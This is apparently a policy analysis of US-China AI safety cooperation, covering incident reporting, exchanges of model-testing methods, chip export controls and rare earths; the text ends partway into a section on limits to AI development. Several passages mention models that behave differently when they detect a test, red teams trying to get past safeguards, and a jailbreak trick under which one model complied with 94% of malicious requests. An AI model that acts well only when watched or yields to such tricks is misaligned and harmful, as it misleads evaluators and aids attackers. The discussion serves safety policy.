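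A warning can also be read as an admission of fault. Company lawyers will worry about lawsuits, and officials in either country may fear punishment for reporting a failure they were responsible for preventing. The usual remedy is a clause stating that a notice does not admit fault or legal responsibility. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Such protections can't stop a rival from using an admission in private, so a government is most likely to report an accident that the victim would soon discover anyway. Those notices are still useful because they arrive before the victim makes an accusation.

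The most serious objection is that a government could use the channel to deceive. It could attack deliberately and then blame a runaway agent, or ask questions to find out what the other side's models can do or which intrusions it has detected. The compliance condition set out earlier is much less reassuring here than for an honest warning, because a government could gain a lot from a successful lie. The channel should therefore never require the receiver to believe a notice or delay its defences. A sender who claims an accident should supply evidence that the receiver can check, and either side should be free to refuse questions that go beyond the event. Governments could still make false claims through the channel, but they can already do so through ambassadors.

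Some American officials worry more broadly about where dialogue could lead. Stan quotes Kratsios, the science adviser, warning that it must not "drift toward global governance". A channel for sharing facts about accidents sets no rules for anyone's models, which is probably why the administration could propose it while rejecting international regulation. The channel would need a national reporting duty to be useful, and that duty is more likely to meet resistance in Washington than the channel itself.

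### Signs that the channel is real

The first sign that the channel exists in practice would be both governments naming the offices that send and receive notices, which they could do without revealing anything about their models. If they still haven't done so by the spring, the channel probably exists only on paper. A test message would be better evidence, especially one sent at night or on a holiday, with a published time for the reply. The two sides could run a test before or during the G20 summit in December.

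A rule requiring American or Chinese developers to report incidents abroad would be stronger still, because officials would have to use political capital at home to pass it. If the governments publish the bilateral text, outsiders could then check whether the rule's threshold matches the one in the text.

The first real notice may remain secret, so a lack of news would not prove that the channel is idle. If a notice becomes public, the important details are who sent it and how soon. A warning about hackers in a third country would be a modest start. If a government reported an accident by one of its own companies before the victim complained, it would be doing what Bessent described in November. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and a reply sent during a new tariff fight would be the best evidence that the channel can keep working through the kind of dispute that halted earlier ones.

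## Exchanging methods for testing models

The incident channel would carry warnings after an AI system has caused trouble, but officials have also discussed cooperating before a model is released. In November Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. The idea goes back at least to the May summit in Beijing, when the two governments were planning a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Neither government had announced by early December that an exchange on testing had begun.

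The two delegations could easily leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they had agreed, because the Chinese wording may imply a stronger commitment. A Phoenix TV report, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), says Bessent hopes to exchange 测试规范, which means testing norms or specifications. Unlike a best practice, which a government can listen to and ignore, a norm implies that both sides should follow it. The wording is a journalist's paraphrase, not Beijing's position.

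### What happens in a test

Testers first choose a danger, such as a model helping with hacking, and write tasks that approximate it. In the next step, called elicitation, they try to get the model's best performance by rewording the request, giving the model tools or allowing it many attempts. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get past the model's safeguards. The developer compares the results with a threshold and decides whether to release the model, add protections or hold it back.

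Small choices in how a test is run can change the result a lot. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. If testers give it ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If an American laboratory reported the first figure and a Chinese laboratory reported the second, they would seem to disagree about the model even though they had measured the same thing.

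Such confusion is likely now. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that tests in both countries are new and mostly unstandardized. He compares them to car crash tests, but notes that models, unlike cars, change after release because developers update them and users discover new abilities.

A harder problem is that some models may behave differently when they detect a test. Neither country is safer if the other releases a model that behaved well only because it was being tested. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested this problem as a subject for technical exchange, along with the design of test environments that can contain a model (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

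### Levels of sharing

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety work with a rival can backfire. Such work can advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or create openings for sabotage or misuse. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of work against these risks. They judge verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be less challenging than evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as testing software or computing clusters.

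Bessent's phrase covers an easier area, protocols ("best practices"), and a harder one, evaluation (testing). Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, while evaluation may require one side to hand over techniques or secrets. The researchers ranked the areas by their own judgement of technical risk and did not compare benefits, so the easier areas are not necessarily more useful. They also say that governments need not avoid the harder areas.

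The table applies their criteria to five things that the two countries could share.

| What is shared | What it reveals about capability | What harm a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and reporting formats | Almost nothing | Almost none |
| General methods | How thorough the testers are | Little, unless the methods include elicitation techniques |
| Test sets | Which abilities the testers worry about and can measure | Developers could train on harmless questions; attackers could learn from dangerous ones |
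| Results | How capable a model is and where its safeguards fail | Attackers would know which model to use |
| A joint test of a model | A good deal about the model and the testers' tools | Theft or sabotage of either |

Elicitation needs special care because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's abilities can also improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now built into some models' standing instructions. However, a country with poor elicitation will underestimate its own models, and it may release one that helps terrorists attack the other country. Each government therefore has some interest in its rival being good at elicitation, even though that is the skill it least wants to teach.

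One compromise is to describe the testing effort without revealing the techniques. A report could state that specialists spent 200 hours trying to overcome the model's refusals, and that they also tested a version without safeguards. Testing without safeguards matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its protections. Singer would similarly let the two sides discuss how to structure a red team, but not how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

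Some infrastructure is also easier to share than its ranking suggests. Inspect, a testing program from Britain's AI safety institute, lets people run evaluations in a standard way and needn't contain any dangerous questions. If laboratories in both countries used the same public software, they could make their results more comparable without sending each other anything.

### A test for help with biological weapons

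Biological weapons are a good first subject because both governments fear that third parties will get them. China's national AI safety framework lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical domains. When Kimmel combined his experts' ratings for feasibility and value, the leading topics included these weapons, biosecurity controls on models and the risks from non-state actors.

In a hypothetical test of whether a model helps beginners, 80 volunteers with no training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as dangerous work. Half can use the model and half can use only a search engine. Eight of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with two of the 40 without it, so the model raises the success rate from 5% to 20%.

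That 15-point difference is uncertain because the groups are so small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the effect could be trivial or alarming. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 22 points. The two sides could discuss how many volunteers a study needs, since the answer would help testers without helping terrorists.

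The rest of the material is more dangerous. A scoring sheet for a real pathogen would list the steps where beginners usually fail, and so would show an attacker where to concentrate. Questions with correct answers would be worse. The test result is also sensitive, because attackers could learn from it that a particular model is worth obtaining, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after release.

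The risk in sharing such questions isn't only that they might leak. The US State Department has for years raised concerns about whether China complies with the convention on biological weapons, so Washington would be reluctant to send Beijing specialist knowledge even over a perfectly secure line. Singer rules out sharing knowledge of this kind. A workable clause would read:

> Each side will describe in writing how it tests whether frontier models can help with biological weapons, including the types of task, the number of participants and how much effort testers made to overcome refusals. Neither side will share test questions, answers or techniques for improving a model's performance.

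There is an American precedent for sharing a method without the secrets behind it. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic built a classifier that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear topics, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. Those developers are a friendly group, and Chinese companies would get a more limited version.

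Other defences can also supplement testing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* includes a suggestion that an initial consensus might cover screening synthetic DNA. If companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences, they can stop some attackers even when a model test has missed the danger.

### Who would do the work

Neither government has a single body that can both test a frontier model and decide what should happen to it. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

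| Body | Role | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US Commerce Department | Tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Agreements are voluntary; it cannot stop a release |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, US Energy Department | Has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk since 2024 | Works in a Top Secret setting |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Connects leading Chinese research institutes | Does not test models itself |
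| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Writes the national framework on AI risks | The framework is guidance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Evaluates models for extreme risks | Has no regulatory authority |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Clears generative AI services for the public | Concentrates on content and data |

CAISI is the natural American participant, but it is in a weak political position. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. The order sets up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Because the benchmark used in that process is classified, American officials cannot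 show it to China, which is another reason to begin with biology and reporting formats.

CnAISDA, China's apparent counterpart to CAISI, is a network, so the exchange would have to involve one of its members. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best candidate. Singer reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's evaluations of extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. This is one person's informal comparison, but it suggests that the two countries' testers could understand each other. An official from the Cyberspace Administration should also attend, because the laboratory can't make Chinese companies adopt anything.

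At their first meeting, the two delegations could compare the safety frameworks and commitments of AI developers in each country. These are already public, so discussing them would reveal very little. Several American developers publish documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they would respond to finding them. In China, 17 companies signed an initial set of voluntary safety commitments drafted by a think tank under the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory also published its own framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization.

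The exchange could still fail if the wrong people attend. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva talks disappointed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent foreign policy officials. They want both delegations to combine senior officials with specialists. The current finance and trade negotiators would have to bring in those specialists from elsewhere.

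### What the two countries have done together

The United States and China have never announced a joint test of a model. The closest official work is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. Thirty countries took part, including both, but the report reviewed existing research and involved no joint testing. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, and an international network of such institutes, of which China is not a member, has run shared exercises.

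Academics from the two countries have cooperated more than officials have. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has supplied more foreign co-authors for American AI safety research since 2017 than any other country, although most American papers have no foreign authors. Senior Chinese computer scientists have also signed joint statements with Western colleagues on limits that AI should never cross. These contacts help researchers find each other, but they do not show that the governments would let them compare sensitive tests. Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers.

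In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites so that both could judge whether their instruments agreed. The United States and China could begin joint AI testing in a similar way. Each would run its own private questions on the same old open-weight model, and they would compare only broad bands of scores. They would learn, without exposing a new model, whether their tests measure the same thing. The first subject should be harmless, such as how often the model states falsehoods.

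### Helping a rival catch up

American critics worry that China will use safety talks to narrow the American lead in AI. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, would pair a targeted dialogue with tighter export controls. It also cites a memo in which Anthropic argues that the American lead is good for safety, because if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time testing them. An exchange of testing methods that also leaked ways to improve models could therefore lead companies to test less.

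The strength of this objection depends on what is exchanged and how much of a lead is left to protect. A common definition of "attempt" won't help anyone build a better model, but an elicitation technique might. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. Chinese developers narrowed the gap without any official exchange on testing. Benchmark scores are a crude measure of a lead, though, and in a close race even a small advantage can matter. That is a good reason to keep elicitation techniques secret, but not to refuse to discuss reporting formats.

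Former American officials say safety talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Beijing would learn about the United States too, but it can already read the long safety reports that American developers publish, so Washington probably has more to gain.

A country that leads in a technology may sometimes want its rival's version to be safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Reporting formats and the design of a volunteer study meet both conditions, while sharing advanced elicitation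 methods would benefit both sides but the methods are too complex to explain without giving away secrets.

### Evaluations as a competitive weapon

Beijing also has reason to be suspicious. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The evaluation also compared costs and counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance.

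Both governments make safety claims that also help their own companies. Asia Society describes American assessments of Chinese models as "sometimes politicized". The State Department has instructed embassies to publicize the dangers of using Chinese models, while Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance (MacCarthy 2026, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*).

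A measurement can be accurate even if the motive for making it was competitive. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a Chinese laboratory can repeat the safeguard test and check the 94% figure. If the figure is right, the weakness endangers China too, because a criminal in any country can use the model. Chinese testers can't check the figure for American models as easily, since American companies officially deny access to users in China. Beijing can fairly complain about that imbalance, even if the solution belongs in separate talks on access to models.

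CAISI could easily reduce the suspicion by publishing safety results separately from prices and political content, and by sending the developer its method beforehand. Politicians would still quote the results that suited them. Pausing publication would avoid further irritation, but it would also deprive Chinese laboratories of evidence they could check.

### What developers must do before release

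Writing in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should go beyond incident notices, which help only after something has gone wrong. He says the logical next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He adds that an idea standing in the way has become policy in the United States, which does leave pre-release testing voluntary.

Abiri is right about the order of events, but a legal duty to test models is much harder to agree on than an exchange of testing methods. China's binding rules already require some security assessments and filings before launch, as The Indian Express explains. MacCarthy says this system exists to control content, though China could easily adapt it to safety. The United States has no such duty to build on and would need to create one.

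MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone restrictions on release until the two sides trust each other more. Until then, they want each country to adopt tests because it finds them useful, without bargaining over what the other does in return. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also told the Brookings audience that standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic than arms control, China Daily reported.

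A modest clause could connect the two approaches without requiring a new American law:

> Before developers release a frontier model, each side will ask them whether they have tested its ability to help with biological weapons and with attacks on computer networks. The two sides will exchange written summaries of the answers once a year, without results for individual models.

A developer could answer "yes" after minimal testing, so the summaries should state how many times the testers tried to defeat the safeguards and how long they spent trying. Each government could also free-ride by sending only what its companies had already published. The two sides can limit this by exchanging summaries on the same day and moving to more sensitive material only after both have sent something new. Outsiders wouldn't see the summaries, but they could see whether the two governments publish a common reporting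 format and whether CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory start using it.

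## Chips and cloud computing

A large shipment of advanced chips can affect which country leads in AI, while a shared format for test results hardly does. The chips that run safety tests can also train a stronger model or process military intelligence, and the seller cannot control how the buyer uses them. Any compute that China gains reduces the American lead, so the problem of relative gains is especially severe for chips.

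Another obstacle is that chips work for years after delivery, even if the political commitment made in exchange for them lapses quickly. If the United States sold chips in return for a promise and China then broke it, the United States could stop further shipments but could not recover the chips already delivered.

Chinese companies can also rent chips through cloud computing instead of buying them. Engineers in Shanghai can send their code and data to a data centre in Malaysia and rent its processors by the hour, so no chip crosses China's border. For several years American rules dealt mainly with shipments, and it was unclear whether they covered these rentals.

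### From the first controls to the H20

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces the present system to a rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the additions that followed in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

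| Date | What Washington did | How companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many chipmaking machines | Nvidia designed slower chips for China, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Covered the slower chips too, and sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Nvidia designed the H20, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad |
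| December 2024 | Added the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese buyers had reportedly stockpiled memory beforehand |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for most of the world | Companies never had to comply, because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May |

Nvidia's H20 chip is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it to China, which in practice stopped sales, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Washington has therefore already used chip exports to bargain with Beijing, but for rare-earth supplies rather than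 a commitment on AI.

After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied the allegations, and officials reportedly urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put this into effect. Officials now review license applications for these sales case by case, whereas they previously presumed that they would refuse them. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the bureau's measure.

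The conditions in the Federal Register protect American buyers as well as national security. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has supplied 400,000 H200s to American customers, it can send China at most 200,000, and the limit rises only if Americans buy more of the ageing chip. Sellers must also show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from American ones, and Chinese buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users.

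Washington also takes a share of the money. According to *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, an izvestia.kiev.ua article relaying a Reuters report, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, which then incur a 25% duty when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

### Why so few H200s reached China

Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", The Straits Times reported. At first, this seems inconsistent with a House Foreign Affairs Committee finding, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

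Both claims can be true, because a licence permits a sale but does not require anyone to buy. The committee's figure also includes AMD's chips and may include weaker Nvidia ones. Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips. At that rate, annual sales would be $9.6 billion, about a fifth of the value of China's AI market, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put at $50 billion last year.

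The evidence suggests that China's government held Chinese companies back, although Bessent's remark makes it sound as though they lost interest. Nvidia told American regulators in August that Beijing had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were interested enough to suggest edits to the American licence conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer told the House committee that the company had collected these suggestions and that he had explained them to US agencies on a call.

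Beijing has good reasons to overrule its companies. Alibaba wants the best chip available this year, while the government wants Chinese chipmakers to have enough customers to improve. Every large order for H200s takes business from Huawei and leaves another data centre dependent on American supplies.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. She did not say why or whether the decision was final. Chinese import limits could explain the halt, as could the political controversy around Nvidia in Washington.

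### The November rule on rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, and the bureau published the rule itself on the 16th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

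The rule closes a gap in the 2023 controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Those controls barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power to such an entity. Demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

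An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 750 of these chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

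| Invented case | Units | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre rents 500 H200s to a Chinese company | 7.9 million | No |
| The same centre rents another 400 to a second Chinese company | 14.2 million | Yes |
| Two centres that share workloads each rent out 400 | 12.6 million | Yes |
| Two unconnected centres each rent out 400 | 6.3 million each | Apparently not |

The limit still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. With 750 chips, that run would take about five months. Today's leading models need far more chip time. Running a finished model for customers is easier to divide among unconnected data centres than training one, so the rule will probably restrict training more.

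WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's abandoned rule would have let companies export more than twice this amount without a licence. The new rule applies to data centre operators, including American ones, as well as exporters. If the operator of a foreign data centre won't identify its customers, the exporter must assume a violation. Services that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt, which could help online retailers and video apps.

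Separate licence requirements now cover chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert chips to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement and that the rule repeals the Biden-era control on exports of model weights.

The bureau may not have the legal power to do all of this. It previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then backed a bill to extend its authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. According to the National Law Review, the bureau now maintains that the 2023 controls always prohibited such rentals. A negotiator should be careful about offering Beijing relief from this rule, since a court might strike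 down part of it without Beijing conceding anything.

### Smuggling and politics

Smuggling also weakens Washington's bargaining position, because Chinese buyers who can get chips illegally have less need of a licence. In one case, smugglers used hair dryers to remove Nvidia's labels, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had acknowledged under oath that some chips were diverted to China, after earlier denying it.

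Since 2024 American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, smuggled some of them to China. When a reporter asked about the case, China's foreign ministry said only that its position on American chips was consistent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026).

American politics has also made concessions on chips harder. Huang resigned in November over a relationship with a woman who is allegedly a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies, and Nvidia has since reinstated him. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal. WilmerHale observes that the Treasury's role in writing the rule points to a split within the administration over whether to issue it. Bessent has since played down his differences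 with Lutnick. Any official who now proposes loosening the controls must expect Congress to ask who benefits.

### Chips against rare earths

China can counter American leverage over chips by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and factory machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to stop work at a plant in Chicago.

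China's restrictions on rare earth exports do damage faster than US chip controls. A data centre keeps running after Washington bans new chip sales and falls behind over years as rivals install better equipment, whereas a car factory stops as soon as its stocks of rare earth magnets run out. Beijing therefore has the stronger threat in a short dispute, though using it gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries.

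Each side's pressure can cancel the other's, as happened in autumn 2025. In late September Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least 50% owned by them. On 9 October Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, including controls on foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. BigGo Finance reports that the Shenzhen meeting left the dispute over rare earths unresolved.

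It is therefore possible to make a deal about supplies, but both countries treat it as a way to buy time. A simple calculation shows why neither would rely on it for long. Suppose that American chips save a Chinese company 10 a year compared with domestic ones, and that a sudden cut-off costs it 40 (both numbers are invented). If r is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, buying American pays only if

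10 × (1 − r) > 40 × r,

which means that r must be below 20%. In October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, Washington stopped sales of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had been buying legally. After three cut-offs in four years, a Chinese planner could reasonably put r above 20%. A new promise from Trump would lower it somewhat, but he cannot bind Congress or the next president.

American carmakers can make the same calculation about magnets. Becoming self-sufficient is expensive and slow in both countries, but a foreign government cannot cut off a domestic supply. The subsidies for Chinese chipmakers and American refineries will probably continue whatever the two leaders sign.

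Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push Chinese chipmakers to improve. Bans probably did strengthen Beijing's resolve to end that dependence, but Beijing now restricts American chips even when Washington allows them, so more sales are unlikely to weaken that resolve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes sales because he thinks they would help China's domestic chip industry. Both have a commercial stake in the outcome, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

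Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's technological edge. Relaxing them would be an even harder concession to reverse than chip sales, because the machines can make new chips for years, while an H200 eventually becomes obsolete.

### Beijing's case

Beijing sees Washington as asking for trust on AI while trying to stop China from building it. A China Daily editorial of 12 November called this contradictory and said that cooperation should come first and competition should stay within limits. American officials' warnings that AI is dangerous are less persuasive if their policy is for the United States to have more of it and China less.

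The November rule led China to add a complaint about sovereignty. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry also said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States enforces its own law on other countries' territory. For example, a Malaysian company that rents out computers in Malaysia can violate an American rule while complying with Malaysian law.

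Beijing's complaint about sovereignty is fair, but its own rare-earth controls of October 2025 would also have required foreign companies to seek Chinese licences for trade between other countries. Its charge that restricting technology contradicts seeking agreement is weaker. The United States and its allies maintained an embargo on advanced technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the negotiations that limited both superpowers' missiles. Rivals can restrict each other's technology and still reach agreements about a shared danger, though the restrictions make each more suspicious of the other's motives.

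Beijing also objects to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel launched it in December 2025. According to VOA (2026), Washington and nine partners, including Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, have signed a San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November. The signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and "non-market policies", and to cooperate to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

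Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines. The State Department says the initiative was not meant to isolate any country and aims to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use their position as leverage. That description almost certainly refers to China's control of rare earths. Members still don't get unrestricted access to American chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration, but the rule that Washington published a day after the announcement requires licences for chip shipments to both.

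The main effect of Pax Silica for anyone drafting an agreement is that chips are no longer a matter for the United States and China alone. If the United States relaxed its chip controls in a deal with China, it would have to explain to nine partners why they should keep policing smugglers.

### Should safety talks involve chips?

Bessent wants to keep the two subjects separate. He says the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories must keep their lead. Events in November partly support him. Beijing threatened countermeasures on November 17, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport the next day, and the leaders discussed AI on the 19th, the day the new rule took effect.

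However, Shenzhen tested this separation only on general language that required almost no concessions from Beijing. The incident channel is not yet working and the talks expected on 27 November remain unconfirmed, so chips may still be delaying the practical work. In Geneva in 2024, Washington also refused to negotiate on chips, and the dialogue stopped after one meeting.

The alternative is to offer chips in return for safety commitments. The magnet deal of 2025 shows that Washington will trade chips for something it needs badly enough, but several things make a similar deal on safety unattractive:

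- Beijing is limiting purchases of the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington will license, so an offer of more H200s is worth little to it.
- Beijing might value newer chips or chipmaking machines more, but those are what Washington most wants to withhold.
- American inspectors could confirm a chip delivery much more easily than China's side of the bargain, such as human control of a weapon.
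- A government that receives payment for reporting accidents may stop reporting when the payments stop, even though the warnings also protect its own people.

Licensing chips in instalments would reduce the risk of being cheated. Washington could license 20,000 chips for each quarter in which the incident channel passed a test, and would lose at most one batch if Beijing stopped answering. Renting out computing power would be safer still for Washington, because an operator can cut off a customer within minutes, but Beijing would be unwise to depend on it for the same reason.

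Some American critics would rather avoid any talks that might weaken the chip export controls. Their fear has some basis, because Washington relaxed the H20 ban and suspended the rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries to calm disputes over trade and minerals. No one has shown that talks about AI safety led to a similar concession, and Washington tightened its controls while the AI dialogue was under way. But the same officials negotiate on trade and AI, so they could easily trade a chip concession for a safety promise. Critics who want to protect the controls would do better to ask for a separate forum for AI safety than to oppose talks altogether.

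The licensing process deserves at least as much of their attention. Even without safety talks, Chinese companies were able to comment through Nvidia on the conditions for H200 sales. The Commerce Department says it is normal to discuss proposed conditions with applicants. It is unclear whether officials adopted the Chinese companies' edits.

A useful commitment would protect the safety talks from the chip dispute without trying to settle it:

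> Disputes about export controls, tariffs or minerals will not interrupt the incident channel or postpone a scheduled meeting of the Dialogue. Either side may raise such disputes in the economic and trade consultations.

This commitment would require neither government to ship or withhold anything, and outsiders could see a breach if a scheduled meeting did not take place. Beijing might object that it lets Washington tighten controls as it likes, which is why the second sentence guarantees a place to complain. The commitment would soon be tested, because the trade truce ends on 10 January, and by 17 February data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must have an American licence to continue doing so.

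## Limits on training and on the pace of development

A cap on training would go further than any export control, because each government would have to stop its own companies from using chips they already own. Neither government has proposed one. Calls for a cap come mostly from people who build AI or study its dangers, and more of them have supported one since this summer's accidents.

### What the advocates want

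On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading American AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They want these tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and did not ask for a slowdown now.

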